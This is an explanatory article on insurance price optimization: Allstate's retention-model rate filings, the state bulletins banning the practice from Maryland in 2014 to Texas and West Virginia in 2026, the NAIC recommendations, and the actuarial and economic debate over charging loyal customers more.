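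But a smooth transition does not require a retention model. Allstate's *Complementary Group Rating* describes how the company replaced the model in Ohio in 2018 with one formula for everyone. Customers due an increase paid up to 1% more, plus 8% of any remaining gap, with a maximum of 5%. Under that formula, both 32-year-old men in Maryland would have paid about 2.7% more. The Ohio formula also left total premium unchanged.

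It limited decreases to 1%, so it did little for customers who were paying too much. The Maryland customer due a decrease of more than $4,300 would have saved about $61 instead of $5.83. A plan can treat customers equally and still be slow to move them to a cost-based price.

Customers might also never reach the indicated premium, though the word "transition" suggests they will. Allstate told Colorado that there was "no mechanism in this process to prioritize or force movement" all the way to that premium, and that the factors would stay fixed until it filed new ones. A customer due a $150 decrease who got $1.92 at every six-month renewal would wait 39 years for the full decrease. Allstate showed Colorado that average premiums had moved closer to the indicated ones with its latest update, but that can happen even if some customers' premiums hardly change.

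Allstate (2019) also argued to Georgia that Table Assignment Number (TAN) Group Rating, a successor to Complementary Group Rating, used only permitted variables. The candidate inputs for its retention model came from the rating plan already on file, plus the premium change and the current premium. But permitted variables can still predict who will stay, as the earlier example with tenure showed, and the candidates still included the current premium, which had closely tracked the large increases in Maryland. Rich Piazza, the chief actuary at Louisiana's insurance department, told The Markup that he objected less to the individual variables than to basing an increase on the probability that a customer would leave.

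Allstate also promised that two customers with identical risks would pay the same, but this promise limits prices only if such customers exist. The company's existing Colorado plan had 43 rating steps and more than 6 × 10³² possible combinations of characteristics, and the company had yet to find two identical policies in any state.

Finally, Allstate argued that its changes did not harm customers because they left total revenue unchanged. An actuary at the Insurance Information Institute similarly wrote in Carrier Management (2016) that the plan maximized retention, not profit. Keeping more customers can lower costs. In an example for Louisiana, Allstate calculated that raising the share of renewing customers from 90% to 92% would cut its expenses from 6.0% to 5.8% of premium. But even if total revenue stays the same, an insurer can charge some customers above cost so that it can charge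 others below it.

The Maryland figures do not appear to add up to an unchanged total. An average decrease of $2.46 on 48,700 policies comes to about $120,000. The 1,831 large increases come to at least $328,000, assuming each was 9.5% of the lowest premium in the group, and the small increases would add more. Allstate may have combined the plan with a request for a general rate increase, which would be a separate matter.

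### Wisconsin and other states

Maryland rejected the filing in May 2014. Geoffrey Cabin, a state regulator, wrote that Allstate had not limited increases in a way that "treats all insureds with like insuring or risk characteristics equally". In July, the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation objected on similar grounds in its *Notice of Intent to Disapprove* (2014), citing premiums based on a policyholder's "modeled reaction to rate changes". Florida's other objections included that Allstate proposed no overall increase when the company's own analysis supported one of 18.2%.

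The practice became more widely known that December, when the Consumer Federation of America (2014) publicized an Allstate filing in Wisconsin with 1,300 pages of tables covering about 100,000 micro-segments. The federation argued that Allstate was pricing on "marketplace considerations" unrelated to risk, and pointed out that a driver's premium could depend on their exact date of birth.

Allstate later told Colorado that the birthdays helped to identify a policy and that it could have used other characteristics instead, which makes their use look less sinister. The federation's broader objection does not depend on the birthdays, because the retention models still influenced which factor each policy received. Allstate called the federation's letter "flawed speculation" and said its own method replaced ad hoc judgment with mathematical rigor.

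Regulators in other states did not always learn what Maryland had decided. Public records label the Maryland filing "withdrawn", and in February 2015 Allstate told Louisiana that no state had disapproved its new cost model and Complementary Group Rating. A Maryland spokesman told The Markup that Allstate had withdrawn the filing only after receiving the denial letter. The reporter Aaron Sankin requested that letter in *Allstate Rate Filing Decision Letters* (2019), and the state first replied that it did not have the letter.

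By March 2016, according to Allstate's letter to Colorado, 19 states had accepted its filings without changes, seven had asked for revisions, and four, including Maryland, were still asking questions. Allstate had withdrawn its filings in another seven. Maryland later approved a heavily modified plan. The revisions included removing the retention models in some states and setting a minimum movement toward the indicated premium in others.

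Regulators did not always examine the model before accepting a filing. Later in 2016 Allstate told Ohio that it used retention models in 23 states. New Mexico officials told The Markup that they did not know whether their state was one of the 23, because they had approved the filing without reviewing it. Nevada officials said that, to their knowledge, Allstate had never had a retention model there, but Allstate disputed this.

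Georgia rejected the TAN plan in 2019 as price optimization. Allstate denied this, although it had used that term for its own pricing in a 2011 securities filing. The factor also appears in Allstate's *New Jersey Private Passenger Auto Insurance Manual Rules* (2019), just before a separate "rate transition factor", but the manual does not show whether a retention model influenced it.

In early 2020, The Markup and Consumer Reports found retention models in Allstate's then-current car insurance filings in ten states: Arizona, Arkansas, Illinois, Iowa, Michigan, Missouri, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Wisconsin. Allstate would not say whether these models worked like the Maryland version. The Markup later reported on similar allegations in California, which became a separate legal case.

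### Why outsiders could check the plan

The Markup and Consumer Reports reviewed hundreds of Allstate filings, and only the Maryland one had enough detail for this analysis. Maryland regulators had asked for more information than Allstate first provided, and the answers went into a public database. In other states, insurers often mark such details as trade secrets when they file them. The Consumer Federation of America publicized the Wisconsin filing and reported a day later that the public could no longer access it.

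The indicated premiums, which came from Allstate's own model, were almost 22% above the current premiums for both men, but the selected premiums were 20% higher for one and 4.8% higher for the other. Without the indicated premiums, an outsider could have supposed that the first man had become a much worse risk. But the filing did not include each customer's predicted chance of leaving, so nobody could test directly how much those predictions affected the price.

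Allstate's 2018 Ohio filing shows that an insurer can disclose much of this without identifying customers. It listed current, indicated and final premium relativities for 273,974 micro-segments, replacing each segment's characteristics with a code. Readers could check whether customers with the same gap between current and indicated relativities received the same change, but not whether the results differed by age, sex or neighborhood.

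## State prohibitions from Maryland in 2014 to Texas in 2026

Maryland rejected Allstate's plan in May 2014, and on October 31 the state's insurance regulator told all property and casualty insurers that they could not use price optimization there. Maryland was the first state to do this. At least 20 others have since issued similar notices, most recently Texas and West Virginia in September and October 2026.

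Most of these notices, often called bans, are bulletins in which a regulator explains how it interprets an existing law, in this case the rule against unfairly discriminatory rates. The notices did not create new law. Their wording differs from state to state, and what they prohibit depends heavily on it.

### Maryland and the notices of 2015

Maryland defined price optimization as varying rates based on factors other than the risk of loss, such as how likely policyholders are to renew or how willing they are to pay more. According to Insurance Journal, the state's bulletin relied on a 1997 case, *Insurance Commissioner v. Engelman*, in which Maryland's Court of Appeals defined unfair discrimination as treating customers of the same class differently "based on something other than actuarial risk".

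This definition compares only customers in the same class and does not specify how narrow a class can be. If an insurer puts almost every customer in a separate class, the regulator has almost nobody to compare. Allstate came close to this with micro-segments that used the oldest driver's exact date of birth.

Insurers that used price optimization in Maryland had until January 1, 2015, to file a corrective action plan. They had to identify the filings involved, describe how they used the technique and set target dates for correcting their rates. The regulator told Insurance Journal that it did not yet know how widespread the practice was. It appeared to be most common in car and home insurance, but the regulator had also noticed it in some commercial property filings.

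Six more states took up the issue by early July 2015, according to the NAIC's summary of their notices. Ohio objected to insurers collecting policyholder data unrelated to risk of loss or expense, and gave them until June 30 to submit new rates. California's notice of February 18 covered pricing based on the willingness of groups, as well as individuals, to pay more. The state told insurers to remove any factor based on price optimization in their next filing. A long legal case against Allstate in California followed.

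New York opened an inquiry instead. In a letter of March 18, it warned insurers that the practice could violate state law and gave them until April 15 to answer questions about their rates. In a memorandum of May 14, Florida told insurers to submit filings to remove price optimization from rates already in effect. Vermont required insurers to disclose in every personal insurance filing whether factors unrelated to risk affected the final premium. Washington reasoned that a customer's unwillingness to shop around does not make that customer more expensive to insure.

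By mid-November, eight more states and the District of Columbia had followed. The law firm Winthrop & Weinstine reported that Minnesota's commerce commissioner, Mike Rothman, called insurers' use of outside consumer data "high-tech price gouging" and ordered them to stop using price optimization in personal policies.

### The NAIC's recommendations

An NAIC task force adopted the white paper on November 19, 2015, and the full membership adopted it the following April. States could follow or ignore its recommendations.

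The task force chose not to recommend a definition of price optimization. Companies used the term for retention models, elasticity of demand, profit maximization and analysis of competitors, among other things. The paper recommended that states apply their existing rule on rates, however the term is defined. An insurer therefore cannot avoid the rule by renaming its method, but each state has to decide which methods break the rule.

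The paper's main recommendation is that two customers with the same risk profile should pay the same premium for the same coverage, apart from temporary differences due to capping or transition rules. It also names four practices that the task force considered inconsistent with the rule against unfair discrimination:

- price elasticity of demand
- propensity to shop for insurance
- retention adjustment at an individual level
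- a policyholder's propensity to ask questions or file complaints

The list applies whether or not the practice appears in the insurer's rating plan, so an insurer cannot comply just by leaving its demand model out of the filing and adjusting premiums afterward.

The list is incomplete, though, because it includes price elasticity without specifying which uses of it are prohibited. An insurer might estimate elasticity only to forecast next year's renewals, without changing anyone's price. The paper's model bulletin, a template for states, is more precise. It prohibits adjusting a rate because of characteristics unrelated to risk, such as an individual's price elasticity.

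The NAIC also recommended allowing insurers to select a rate between the current and indicated rates, provided that their reasons reflect expected losses and expenses. Allstate's defense that its premiums always fell within this range is therefore incomplete, because it does not address why Allstate chose them. An insurer that has too little data to trust the indicated rate can meet the requirement on reasons, but one that selects the same rate because it expects customers to stay cannot. A regulator cannot determine the insurer's reason from the rate alone.

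### Texas, West Virginia and the other later notices

Connecticut issued a bulletin two weeks after the task force's vote. The state gave insurers 60 days to submit revised filings and threatened to discipline any that it later found had used price optimization or failed to disclose it, Insurance Journal reported. Missouri followed in January 2016. Its insurance regulator warned that older customers were most at risk because they tend to be more loyal, according to Insurance Journal's *Missouri Joins Other States in Barring Insurers’ Use of Price Optimization* (2016).

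After Virginia sent insurers a letter in April 2016, Insurance Journal's *Virginia Reminds Insurers* (2016) counted 19 jurisdictions with such notices. New notices then became rare. In 2024, Michigan issued a bulletin prohibiting pricing based on a customer's willingness to pay. Ray Sugrim, an insurance editor, wrote that Michigan reviews all rate filings for price optimization and requires companies to attest that they are not using it.

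Texas acted during a political dispute over the cost of home insurance. On August 24, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott directed the state's insurance department to issue a bulletin against price optimization, citing a 79% increase in the average homeowner's premium over six years. He announced Commissioner's Bulletin B-0007-26 on September 1, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas Insurers Warned Against Illegal 'Price Optimization' Practices* (2026).

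The bulletin applies to every insurance product the department regulates, so it is broader than notices limited to personal insurance. It covers any use of price optimization in ratemaking, pricing or a rating plan, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott reminds insurers of Texas price optimization ban* (2026). The announcement threatened enforcement but did not name an insurer that used price optimization or estimate how much the practice had contributed to the 79% increase.

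The Texas Department of Insurance's *TDI issues guidance to safeguard consumers from discriminatory pricing* (2026) gives an example of discriminatory pricing in which a company charges long-term customers more because it assumes they are less likely to shop around. "Insurance is about pricing risk, not pricing the customer," said the commissioner, Amanda Crawford. The department's earlier *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0003-26* (2026) reminded companies in June that decisions made or supported by artificial intelligence must comply with the laws on unfair discrimination.

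On September 16 the department said it would enforce the price optimization bulletin. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Abbott Announces TDI Actions Aimed at Lowering Insurance Costs in Texas* (2026) reported that the department had also identified possible changes to state law for the next legislative session, including to rate reviews and renewal-price notices.

West Virginia issued its bulletin, IB 26-03, in October under the same title that Maryland used in 2014, "Unfair Discrimination in Rating: Price Optimization". Rabb reported that this bulletin, too, defines price optimization as varying rates based on factors other than risk. The Consumer Federation of America had earlier warned the state's insurance commissioner that Allstate had filed a price optimization plan there, whose status was "acknowledged".

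In February 2026, an Insurance Journal columnist counted such notices from at least 18 states and the District of Columbia. The lists published in 2015 and 2016, together with later notices from Michigan, Texas and West Virginia, name 21 states and the District. That total excludes New York, which opened an inquiry, and there may be others. According to the consumer group United Policyholders, some states, including Illinois, deliberately did not act. Illinois does not apply the usual rule against unfairly discriminatory rates to car or home insurance, so its regulator had less law to interpret.

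### What each definition prohibits

The definitions fall into four broad types, which can be compared using the suburb from the earlier discussion of ratebook optimization. Costs in that suburb support a factor of 1.20, but the software proposes 1.26 for every driver there because few of them switch insurers.

| What the rule examines | Example | Does it prohibit the factor of 1.26? |
|---|---|---|
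| Willingness to pay | California's notice | Yes, because it covers groups |
| Whether a factor is related to risk | Maryland's bulletin | Unclear, because territory does predict claims |
| Use of personal data unrelated to risk | Texas governor's directive | Unclear, because the insurer may need only average renewal rates |
| Whether price differences match cost differences | Virginia's letter | Yes, unless the cost estimate is too uncertain to tell |

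A rule against pricing by willingness to pay depends on the insurer's reason for the price, so it can apply to the suburb's markup even though territory is a legitimate rating variable. But the regulator needs evidence of that reason. Michigan allows insurers to group risks, use data analytics and modify actuarial rates by judgment, as long as the method is not based on willingness to pay. An insurer could use a demand model to choose 1.26 and then describe the choice as actuarial judgment, and the regulator might have to see the model to find out.

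Maryland's wording could mean either that each variable must be related to risk or that the amount of each price difference must be. Under the weaker first reading, territory and the factor of 1.26 both pass. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Directs the Texas Department of Insurance to Address Rising Property* shows how this might work in practice. It recommends auditing pricing algorithms to make sure that insurers can "demonstrate clear risk-correlation for all pricing factors". A driver's age would probably pass this test easily, even if the insurer charged the wrong amount for it.

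Maryland's definition also mentions only risk of loss, while Ohio's and Texas's include expenses. Taken literally, Maryland's version would prohibit insurers from charging more to customers who cost more to serve. Including expenses fixes this without doing much to justify a loyalty penalty.

Abbott's directive described price optimization as setting rates with personal data unrelated to the insured risk. This clearly covers an insurer that buys shopping records to find out who compares prices, but may not cover one that calculates average renewal rates for each suburb from its own records. The department's bulletin used the broader test of whether factors are unrelated to risk or expense, wherever the data came from.

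Virginia's rule requires price differences for the same coverage to be based on differences in expected losses or expenses, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Groups Applaud Virginia Commissioner Cunningham for Banning Price Optimization* (2016). A regulator can apply this rule without knowing why the insurer chose a price or what data it used, but does need a reliable estimate of the cost.

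That estimate always has a margin of error, which an optimizer can exploit. Suppose the data support any factor from 1.10 to 1.30 in two suburbs. If the insurer chooses 1.10 where people shop around and 1.30 where they do not, customers in the second suburb pay 18% more for the same estimated cost. Each factor looks reasonable on its own, and the regulator can see the pattern only by comparing many selected factors with customers' predicted behavior. The NAIC asked whether an indication should be a single number or any value within a confidence interval, but left the answer to the states.

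Texas also seems to have adopted a rule about outcomes. According to Sugrim's summary of the bulletin, the department said that price optimization has no universally accepted definition, but that charging different premiums to two customers with the same risk profile is always unfairly discriminatory. Abbott's office described the prohibited result as different premium *increases* for such customers, which is a different requirement. If one customer pays $900, another pays $950 and both should pay $1,000, they need increases of about 11% and 5%. Giving them the same increase would preserve the difference in price. A strict rule of equal premiums could also prohibit ordinary capping.

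### How insurers could comply in form

The NAIC's list prohibits retention adjustments only "at an individual level". An insurer could instead calculate each rating class's average chance of renewal and charge more to classes whose customers tend to stay. Insurers drew a similar distinction in their defense, saying they analyzed consumer data to rate groups of customers, not individuals, according to Insurance Journal's *States Probing Insurers’ Use of Price Optimization in Rating* (2015).

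Other parts of the white paper partly close this gap by requiring group adjustments to be based on cost. California's notice addresses groups directly, and Insurance Journal (2015) reported that Florida objected to charging market segments different prices "with reduced regard for expected losses and expenses". But an insurer in a state that copied only the four practices could argue that it may adjust prices for groups.

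The groups can also be very small. The NAIC suggested that states might set a minimum class size for price optimization, but it finally recommended only that classes not be so small that they have little statistical reliability. It accepted large numbers of rating cells (combinations of rating variables) as long as both the classes and their factors were based on cost.

The model bulletin is slightly weaker. Its sentence about rating cells requires the *classifications* to be based on expected losses, expenses or other supportable risk characteristics, but does not mention the rating factors. Insurance Journal's *Delaware Bans Use of Price Optimization in Insurance Pricing* (2015) quotes the same wording from Delaware's bulletin. Under this wording, an insurer could define its classes by risk and then use a demand model to choose the factor for each one. The model bulletin's general rule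 that price differences must reflect cost would still apply, but the insurer could cite the more specific sentence in its defense.

The rule of equal prices for equal risk has a similar weakness, because a risk profile includes only the variables in the insurer's own rating plan. If the plan includes tenure, long-standing and newer customers count as having different risk profiles, so the rule does not require equal prices for them, even if they cost the same to insure. A regulator can reject tenure as a variable, but this is harder if tenure also helps to predict claims.

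The model bulletin also exempts capping and transitional pricing "when applied on a group basis". Suppose an insurer divides customers into two groups by risk and caps increases at 5% in one and 15% in the other. It could choose those caps because its model predicts that the first group would leave over larger increases. The bulletin requires insurers to treat similarly situated policyholders the same, but the insurer could reply that the two groups are not similarly situated. A state could prevent this by requiring a cost-based reason for any difference between caps.

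The white paper does not address the use of price optimization in marketing or in deciding which customers to accept. Its definition of a rating variable includes placing customers in different price tiers within a company, but not placing them in different companies. An insurance group with two companies could therefore advertise the cheaper one mainly to people who shop around and leave inert customers in the more expensive one. Each company would charge the same premium to customers with the same risk profile, but the group would still charge more for inertia. The paper's equal-price recommendation would not clearly prohibit this, though other laws might.

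### What is known about enforcement

The notices set deadlines for new filings, but little public information shows how many insurers changed their prices. The NAIC wrote that many states had never received a filing in which an insurer disclosed using price optimization. Many large insurers had told Earnix in 2013 that they used it, so the lack of disclosures was weak evidence of compliance. Regulators also lacked the data to evaluate most insurers' models independently and had to rely on insurers to report their indicated rates accurately.

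The Consumer Federation of America (2018), which had campaigned for the notices, still did not know what effect they had had more than two years after most of them were issued. It wrote to 20 insurance departments to ask whether companies had changed their rating plans and whether the departments had rejected any plans because of price optimization. It also asked whether regulators had the resources to detect the practice, and whether their states required enough transparency to find evidence of it.

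The results of these prohibitions are best documented for Allstate, whose plans Maryland and Georgia rejected. In Ohio, the company did not drop its retention model until 2018, three years after the deadline in the state's bulletin. In early 2020, four years after Missouri issued its bulletin, The Markup and Consumer Reports still found such models in Allstate's filings in Missouri and nine other states. This does not prove that Allstate was violating Missouri's rule, because the models' effect on prices is unknown.

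Michigan was another of the ten states, and its later attestation requirement makes it harder for an insurer to stay silent about price optimization. However, an insurer that thinks the term refers only to individual pricing could honestly sign the attestation while using a demand model to adjust its ratebook. This would be harder if insurers had to attest that no prediction of customers' reactions influenced any rate they selected.

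Insurers could also challenge a regulator's reading of the law. *West Virginia Code §33-20-3* requires insurers to consider expenses, underwriting judgment and "any other reasonable considerations" when setting rates, provided that these apply to all risks in substantially the same circumstances. An insurer might argue that competition is a reasonable consideration and that its demand model treats all customers with the same characteristics alike. The state could reply that two customers with the same expected costs are in the same circumstances, even if one is more likely to leave.

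## The dispute among actuaries, insurers and consumer groups

The American Academy of Actuaries (2015), a professional association, sent the NAIC several comment letters while the NAIC was drafting its 2015 white paper. The Academy wanted regulators to judge the prices an insurer finally selects, however it arrives at them. In its July 31 letter, the Academy wrote that state laws could already stop unfairly discriminatory pricing, whether the insurer used optimized results, "pure judgment, or some other technique". In October the Academy asked the NAIC to delete its list of prohibited practices, but the NAIC kept it. The Consumer Federation of America argued that price optimization itself was unfairly discriminatory.

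### Judgment and software

Actuaries who defend optimization point out that insurers have always adjusted indicated rates. The Academy proposed a table comparing the traditional approach with optimization for the white paper. In the table, insurers using either approach consider competition, demand, marketing objectives and regulation when selecting adjustments. The only difference listed was that the traditional assessment was "qualitative" and the optimized one "quantitative".

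The Academy also listed five elements of price optimization: an estimate of costs, an estimate of market conditions, business objectives, constraints, and an algorithm that combines them. The estimates could come from "assumptions" instead of models. By that standard, a manager who guesses that customers in one city will tolerate an increase may have every element except the algorithm.

This argument works well against broadly worded rules. The Academy noted that some state notices seemed to prohibit looking at competitors' rates, which insurers had long done. In *The Price of Loyalty*, a column for Australia's Actuaries Institute, Huang adds that a strict ban might inadvertently cover simple discounts aimed at younger customers.

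But the algorithm changes which customers pay more. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 small groups of customers with the same expected cost, and a manager raises the premium by 5% for half of them and cuts it by 5% for the other half. If the manager is only guessing, inert customers will fall into both halves about equally and pay no more on average than anyone else. A demand model that sorts the same groups by predicted retention will put most inert customers in the half that pays more, even though premiums differ from cost by the same amount as before. According to the NAIC's summary, the Consumer Federation made this objection, saying that optimization adds "a systematic component" to rates that has nothing to do with expected losses or expenses.

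Software could be easier to oversee than a manager's judgment because regulators can inspect a written objective, but only if the insurer discloses it. The NAIC noted that regulators sometimes have to review selected factors without knowing how optimization influenced them. The Academy attributed this difficulty mainly to increasingly complex rating plans, but conceded that optimization made reviews take more time and effort.

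### Equal premiums for equal risks

Insurers told the NAIC that critics were really objecting to individual price optimization. The Academy wrote in 2015 that drivers in Britain with identical risk characteristics could get different premiums on different days, and that it knew of no US state that would allow this in personal insurance. By contrast, an insurer that optimizes its ratebook charges the same premium to everyone with the same risk profile.

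As the suburb example showed, this does not stop the insurer from charging a larger markup to groups whose members tend to stay. Age could be used in the same way as territory, because it helps predict who will renew. Thomas cites a 2005 study by the economist Mark Israel of a car insurer in Georgia, where 11% of customers under 55 left after one year, compared with 8% of those aged 55 and over. Customers who had been with the insurer for five years were less likely to leave than those who had been with it for one. Israel attributed about three-quarters of that difference to the kinds of people who remained, and a quarter to the effect of staying itself. A factor for tenure therefore mostly identifies people who were already unlikely to leave when they joined.

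### Steadier premiums

The Casualty Actuarial Society told the NAIC that optimization may make rates more stable and limit disruption for policyholders. A new cost model can change many premiums sharply at once, and insurers can use optimization to look for a less disruptive set of changes. The NAIC added that this might indirectly help customers who do not want to shop for insurance regularly. However, insurers that optimize for profit charge these same customers more.

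The Consumer Federation replied that no evidence supported these benefits, and that insurers had selected rates below the indicated ones for decades without optimization. A capping rule can slow increases by the same amount for everyone, and Allstate eventually replaced its retention model in Ohio with a single formula. The federation also argued that customers should see the true cost of their insurance so that they can shop around. This objection also applies to capping, which delays the full price.

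A retention model predicts which customers will leave after a price increase, so it can't be relied on to identify those the increase would disrupt most, which would be an advantage over a cap. A captive customer might struggle badly with a 15% increase but renew anyway because no other insurer will offer cover, and the model would classify that increase as harmless.

### What a loyal customer costs

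Insurers have a better argument when they say that retention affects costs. They spend money on advertising, commissions and quotes to win each customer, and recover it over the years the customer stays. An insurer that loses fewer customers has fewer to replace, so a price adjustment unrelated to cost can still lower its long-term costs. The Consumer Federation found it unclear how this could happen.

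But this saving is a reason to charge loyal customers less. In the earlier invented example, each customer cost $800 a year, and 80% of shoppers and 90% of inert customers renewed. Suppose it also costs $120 to win each customer. If those renewal rates hold every year, shoppers stay for five years on average and inert customers for ten (1 / (1 − r), where r is the renewal rate). Spread over those years, the $120 comes to $24 a year for a shopper and $12 for an inert customer. On cost alone, ignoring interest, the inert customer should pay $12 a year less. At the profit-maximizing prices in that example, the inert customer paid $150 more.

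Insurers could argue that higher retention lowers expenses for everyone. In Allstate's Louisiana example, raising retention from 90% to 92% saved 0.2% of premium, or about $2 on a $1,000 policy. Even if the insurer passed on the full saving, a customer with that policy would still pay more if the markup exceeded $2.

Loyal customers could cost more to insure if they made more claims. Thomas explains that this might happen because people who know they are riskier than their insurer realizes may expect worse prices elsewhere, so they put up with increases. Older research that Thomas cites found that the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, tends to be lower for long-standing policies. This does not settle whether loyal customers cost more, because the ratio could be lower due to fewer claims or higher premiums. An insurer whose loyal customers do cost more can show this from its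 claims records and include the extra cost in the cost-based rate without modeling who will leave.

### What "actuarially sound" covers

Much of the professional dispute concerns the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988). Its four principles are, in substance:

1. A rate is an estimate of the expected value of future costs.
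2. A rate provides for all the costs of transferring the risk.
3. A rate provides for the costs of an individual risk transfer, which the actuary may estimate from similar risks if the individual's own record reveals too little.
4. An actuarially sound estimate of all the expected future costs of an individual risk transfer is a reasonable rate, and it is not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

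An estimate is actuarially sound if it follows the first three principles. The costs include the cost of capital, so the rate includes a profit that should give the insurer an appropriate return. Marketing goals and competition matter only to the extent that they affect future costs.

Consumer groups can rely on the first principle. If an insurer raises a figure because the customer will probably stay, the result is no longer an estimate of cost, so it is not a rate under this definition. But the society limited the principles to estimating costs and wrote in the conclusion that "other business considerations are also a part of ratemaking". If an actuary estimates a policy's cost at $1,000 and calls that figure actuarially sound, and a manager then charges $1,050, the actuary has not broken any of the four principles. The fourth principle does not prohibit the extra $50 either, because it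 gives one way for a rate to be acceptable without ruling out others.

The Academy relied on this division of labor. It described optimization as a step in which "the business manager goes from cost-based rates to final prices", and in its October letter it urged the NAIC to distinguish consistently between "rate" and "price". However, state law also covers the manager's step, because it applies to the rates that an insurer files, including any adjustments for business reasons.

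On July 2 the Academy had suggested a broader view of soundness, in which factors within a reasonable range of the indication "could be considered actuarially sound regardless of the method" used to select them. This view would allow the tactic described earlier, in which an insurer picks factors from the low end of the range for customers who shop around and from the high end for those who do not.

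### The current standards

The society's board rescinded the principles in December 2020, explaining in *CAS Rescinds Statements of Principles* that they predated the profession's standards of practice, which by then numbered more than 50. Robert Hunter of the Consumer Federation, who was also a member of the society, objected that the decision opened a back door for actuaries to call optimized prices actuarially sound, according to Carrier Management (2021). In March 2021 the NAIC's actuarial task force voted unanimously to ask the society to reverse the decision.

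The Casualty Actuarial Society reinstated the ratemaking principles in May "for reference for U.S.-regulated ratemaking", and they still have that status. People had told the board that actuaries often cited the principles in rate filings, litigation and expert testimony, according to *CAS Board Agrees to Reinstate Ratemaking Principles*.

The Consumer Federation of America (2021) had argued that the standards of practice could not replace the principles because none of the standards applied to final rates. The history of the main standard supports this. In 2009 the society asked the Actuarial Standards Board, which writes standards for US actuaries, to write a standard on ratemaking. The board found "significant differences of opinion within the profession" about pricing, price optimization and rate filings, so it limited its *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 53* (2017) to estimates of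 future costs. When someone warned that the word "changing" in an early draft might seem to refer to the price charged to a policyholder, the board's reviewers (2016) removed it.

The standard took effect in August 2018. The board had said it would then consider another standard, on rate filings, to address price optimization and unfair discrimination. The Actuarial Standards Board's *ASB 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists no such standard among its property and casualty projects. It does list a revision of the standard on profit provisions, and the board has since released a second draft. That draft also concerns provisions within a cost estimate, so it would not cover a markup that a manager adds later.

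The actuarial profession came closest to defining a fair price in the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005), on risk classification. The standard defines rates within a classification system as equitable, or fair, if differences between them "reflect material differences in expected cost". A markup for loyalty does not meet this definition. But the standard governs how actuaries design and review risk classes, so a manager who later sets the price could ignore it.

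That definition may also disappear. In its proposed revision, *Risk Classification*, the Actuarial Standards Board leaves it out of the guidance and instead tells actuaries to consider "unintended bias", which it defines as effects on particular people that a classification framework was not intentionally designed to produce. Comments closed in May 2024, and the revision was still in development at the end of 2025. The new wording could cover the markup on inert customers, but only if that markup comes from the risk classes themselves. The draft also has a section on legally protected classes, which would help only those inert customers who belong to one.

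### Who shops around

Consumer advocates told the NAIC that optimization would harm low-income and minority customers in particular, because they have fewer options and shop around less. Hartwig, then president of the Insurance Information Institute, called the claim about low-income customers "entirely unsubstantiated", and each side could cite a survey to support its position.

| Survey | What it measured | Lower incomes | Higher incomes |
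|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance Information Institute | Compared prices when last buying car insurance | 68% (under $35,000) | 61% (above $100,000) |
| Insurance Research Council, 2015 | Shopped for car insurance in the past 12 months | 21% (under $20,000) | 26% ($100,000 or more) |

Both results can be true, because someone who compared five quotes in 2009 and has renewed ever since counts as a shopper in the first survey but not in the second. The second survey's question is more relevant to renewal pricing, and on that question the lowest and highest income groups differed by only five percentage points.

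The Insurance Research Council's results by ethnicity do not support a general claim about minority customers' shopping habits. Black respondents were the most likely to have shopped, at 33%, and Hispanic respondents the least likely, at 22%. Consumer groups also cited a 2012 Deloitte survey in which 58% of drivers said they rarely or never shopped for car insurance. This suggests that many drivers were inert, but it is not evidence that they were poor.

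Shopping has since become more common, so these percentages may be out of date. Even current surveys of shopping could not show who pays the markups, because an optimizer responds to the chance of renewal. A household may request quotes every year and still renew because every other offer is worse. Settling the question would require comparing markups over expected cost across income and ethnic groups. The Maryland filing allowed part of that comparison for Allstate because it contained indicated premiums, but it did not record income or race.

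### Effects on competition

The economic case for charging new customers less is that it makes insurers compete harder. Thomas models a market in which two insurers sell compulsory cover and all customers cost the same to insure. Switching takes time and effort, which Thomas expresses as a sum of money between zero and a maximum, t. Both insurers end up charging new customers t/3 above cost and renewing customers 2t/3 above cost. If a policy costs the insurer $800 and t is $300, new customers pay $900 and renewing customers pay $1,000.

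Each year, one-third of customers switch because they value the effort of switching at less than the $100 they would save. Those who switch value their effort at $50 on average, or about $17 when spread over all customers. This effort doesn't benefit society, because the policies are identical. If both insurers charged everyone the same price, nobody would have a reason to switch.

In this model, each insurer can count on some of its own customers to renew without comparing prices, but it can win the other's customers only with a better offer. The insurers thus disagree about which customers are sensitive to price, so they compete harder, each cutting prices to win the other's customers. Thomas therefore expects inertia pricing to lower the industry's profits and the average premium.

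The model assumes that the effort of switching varies at random from year to year, for example because a customer is busy one spring and free the next, so over time everyone takes a turn at paying the higher price. This assumption is important for fairness because in reality some people are inert every year, and they would keep paying for other people's discounts.

The conclusion can also reverse if insurers agree about which customers are insensitive to price. If every insurer expects older people to stay, older people will get high quotes wherever they look. Thomas suggests that this kind of pricing is more likely to raise the industry's profits and leave customers as a whole worse off. Ratebook optimization, which US insurers defended as fairer, could do more harm overall than charging extra at renewal, because a ratebook relies largely on characteristics such as age and territory that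 every insurer can observe.

For the same reason, Thomas expected a ban on higher renewal prices to do less for customers overall than a ban on age-based pricing that doesn't reflect risk. Britain has since banned higher renewal prices. Thomas also suggested a milder remedy, in which each renewal notice would state how much less a new customer with the same risk would pay. According to Huang, a 2025 paper by Huang and Shimao found that regulating price optimization has smaller effects in more competitive markets.

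Another common defense of price discrimination, that it lets sellers provide services they could not provide at a single price, hardly applies to insurance. Thomas gives the example of a consultant who could write a report for $1,500, for which one client would pay up to $700 and another up to $1,000. No single price would cover the cost, but if the consultant charges them $650 and $950, everyone gains. Most drivers, however, have to buy insurance whatever the pricing method, so lower prices bring in few new customers, and each extra policy brings substantial claims costs.

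### Disagreements about fairness

Better data could settle much of this dispute, including who pays the markups and whether average premiums fall. If poorer customers turned out to pay no more than others and premiums were lower on average, the Consumer Federation would lose some of its arguments. But one driver could still pay $150 more than another who costs the same to insure, which the federation considers unfair in itself. Someone who thinks a price is fair as long as the customer is free to refuse it would not object, though that view is harder to defend when the law requires drivers to have insurance or the customer is captive.

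In its July 2 letter, the Academy asked the NAIC whether using price optimization is unfair discrimination in itself, or whether regulators should look only at the result. If only the result matters, an insurer's reason for choosing a price is irrelevant. The NAIC's recommendations do give weight to that reason.

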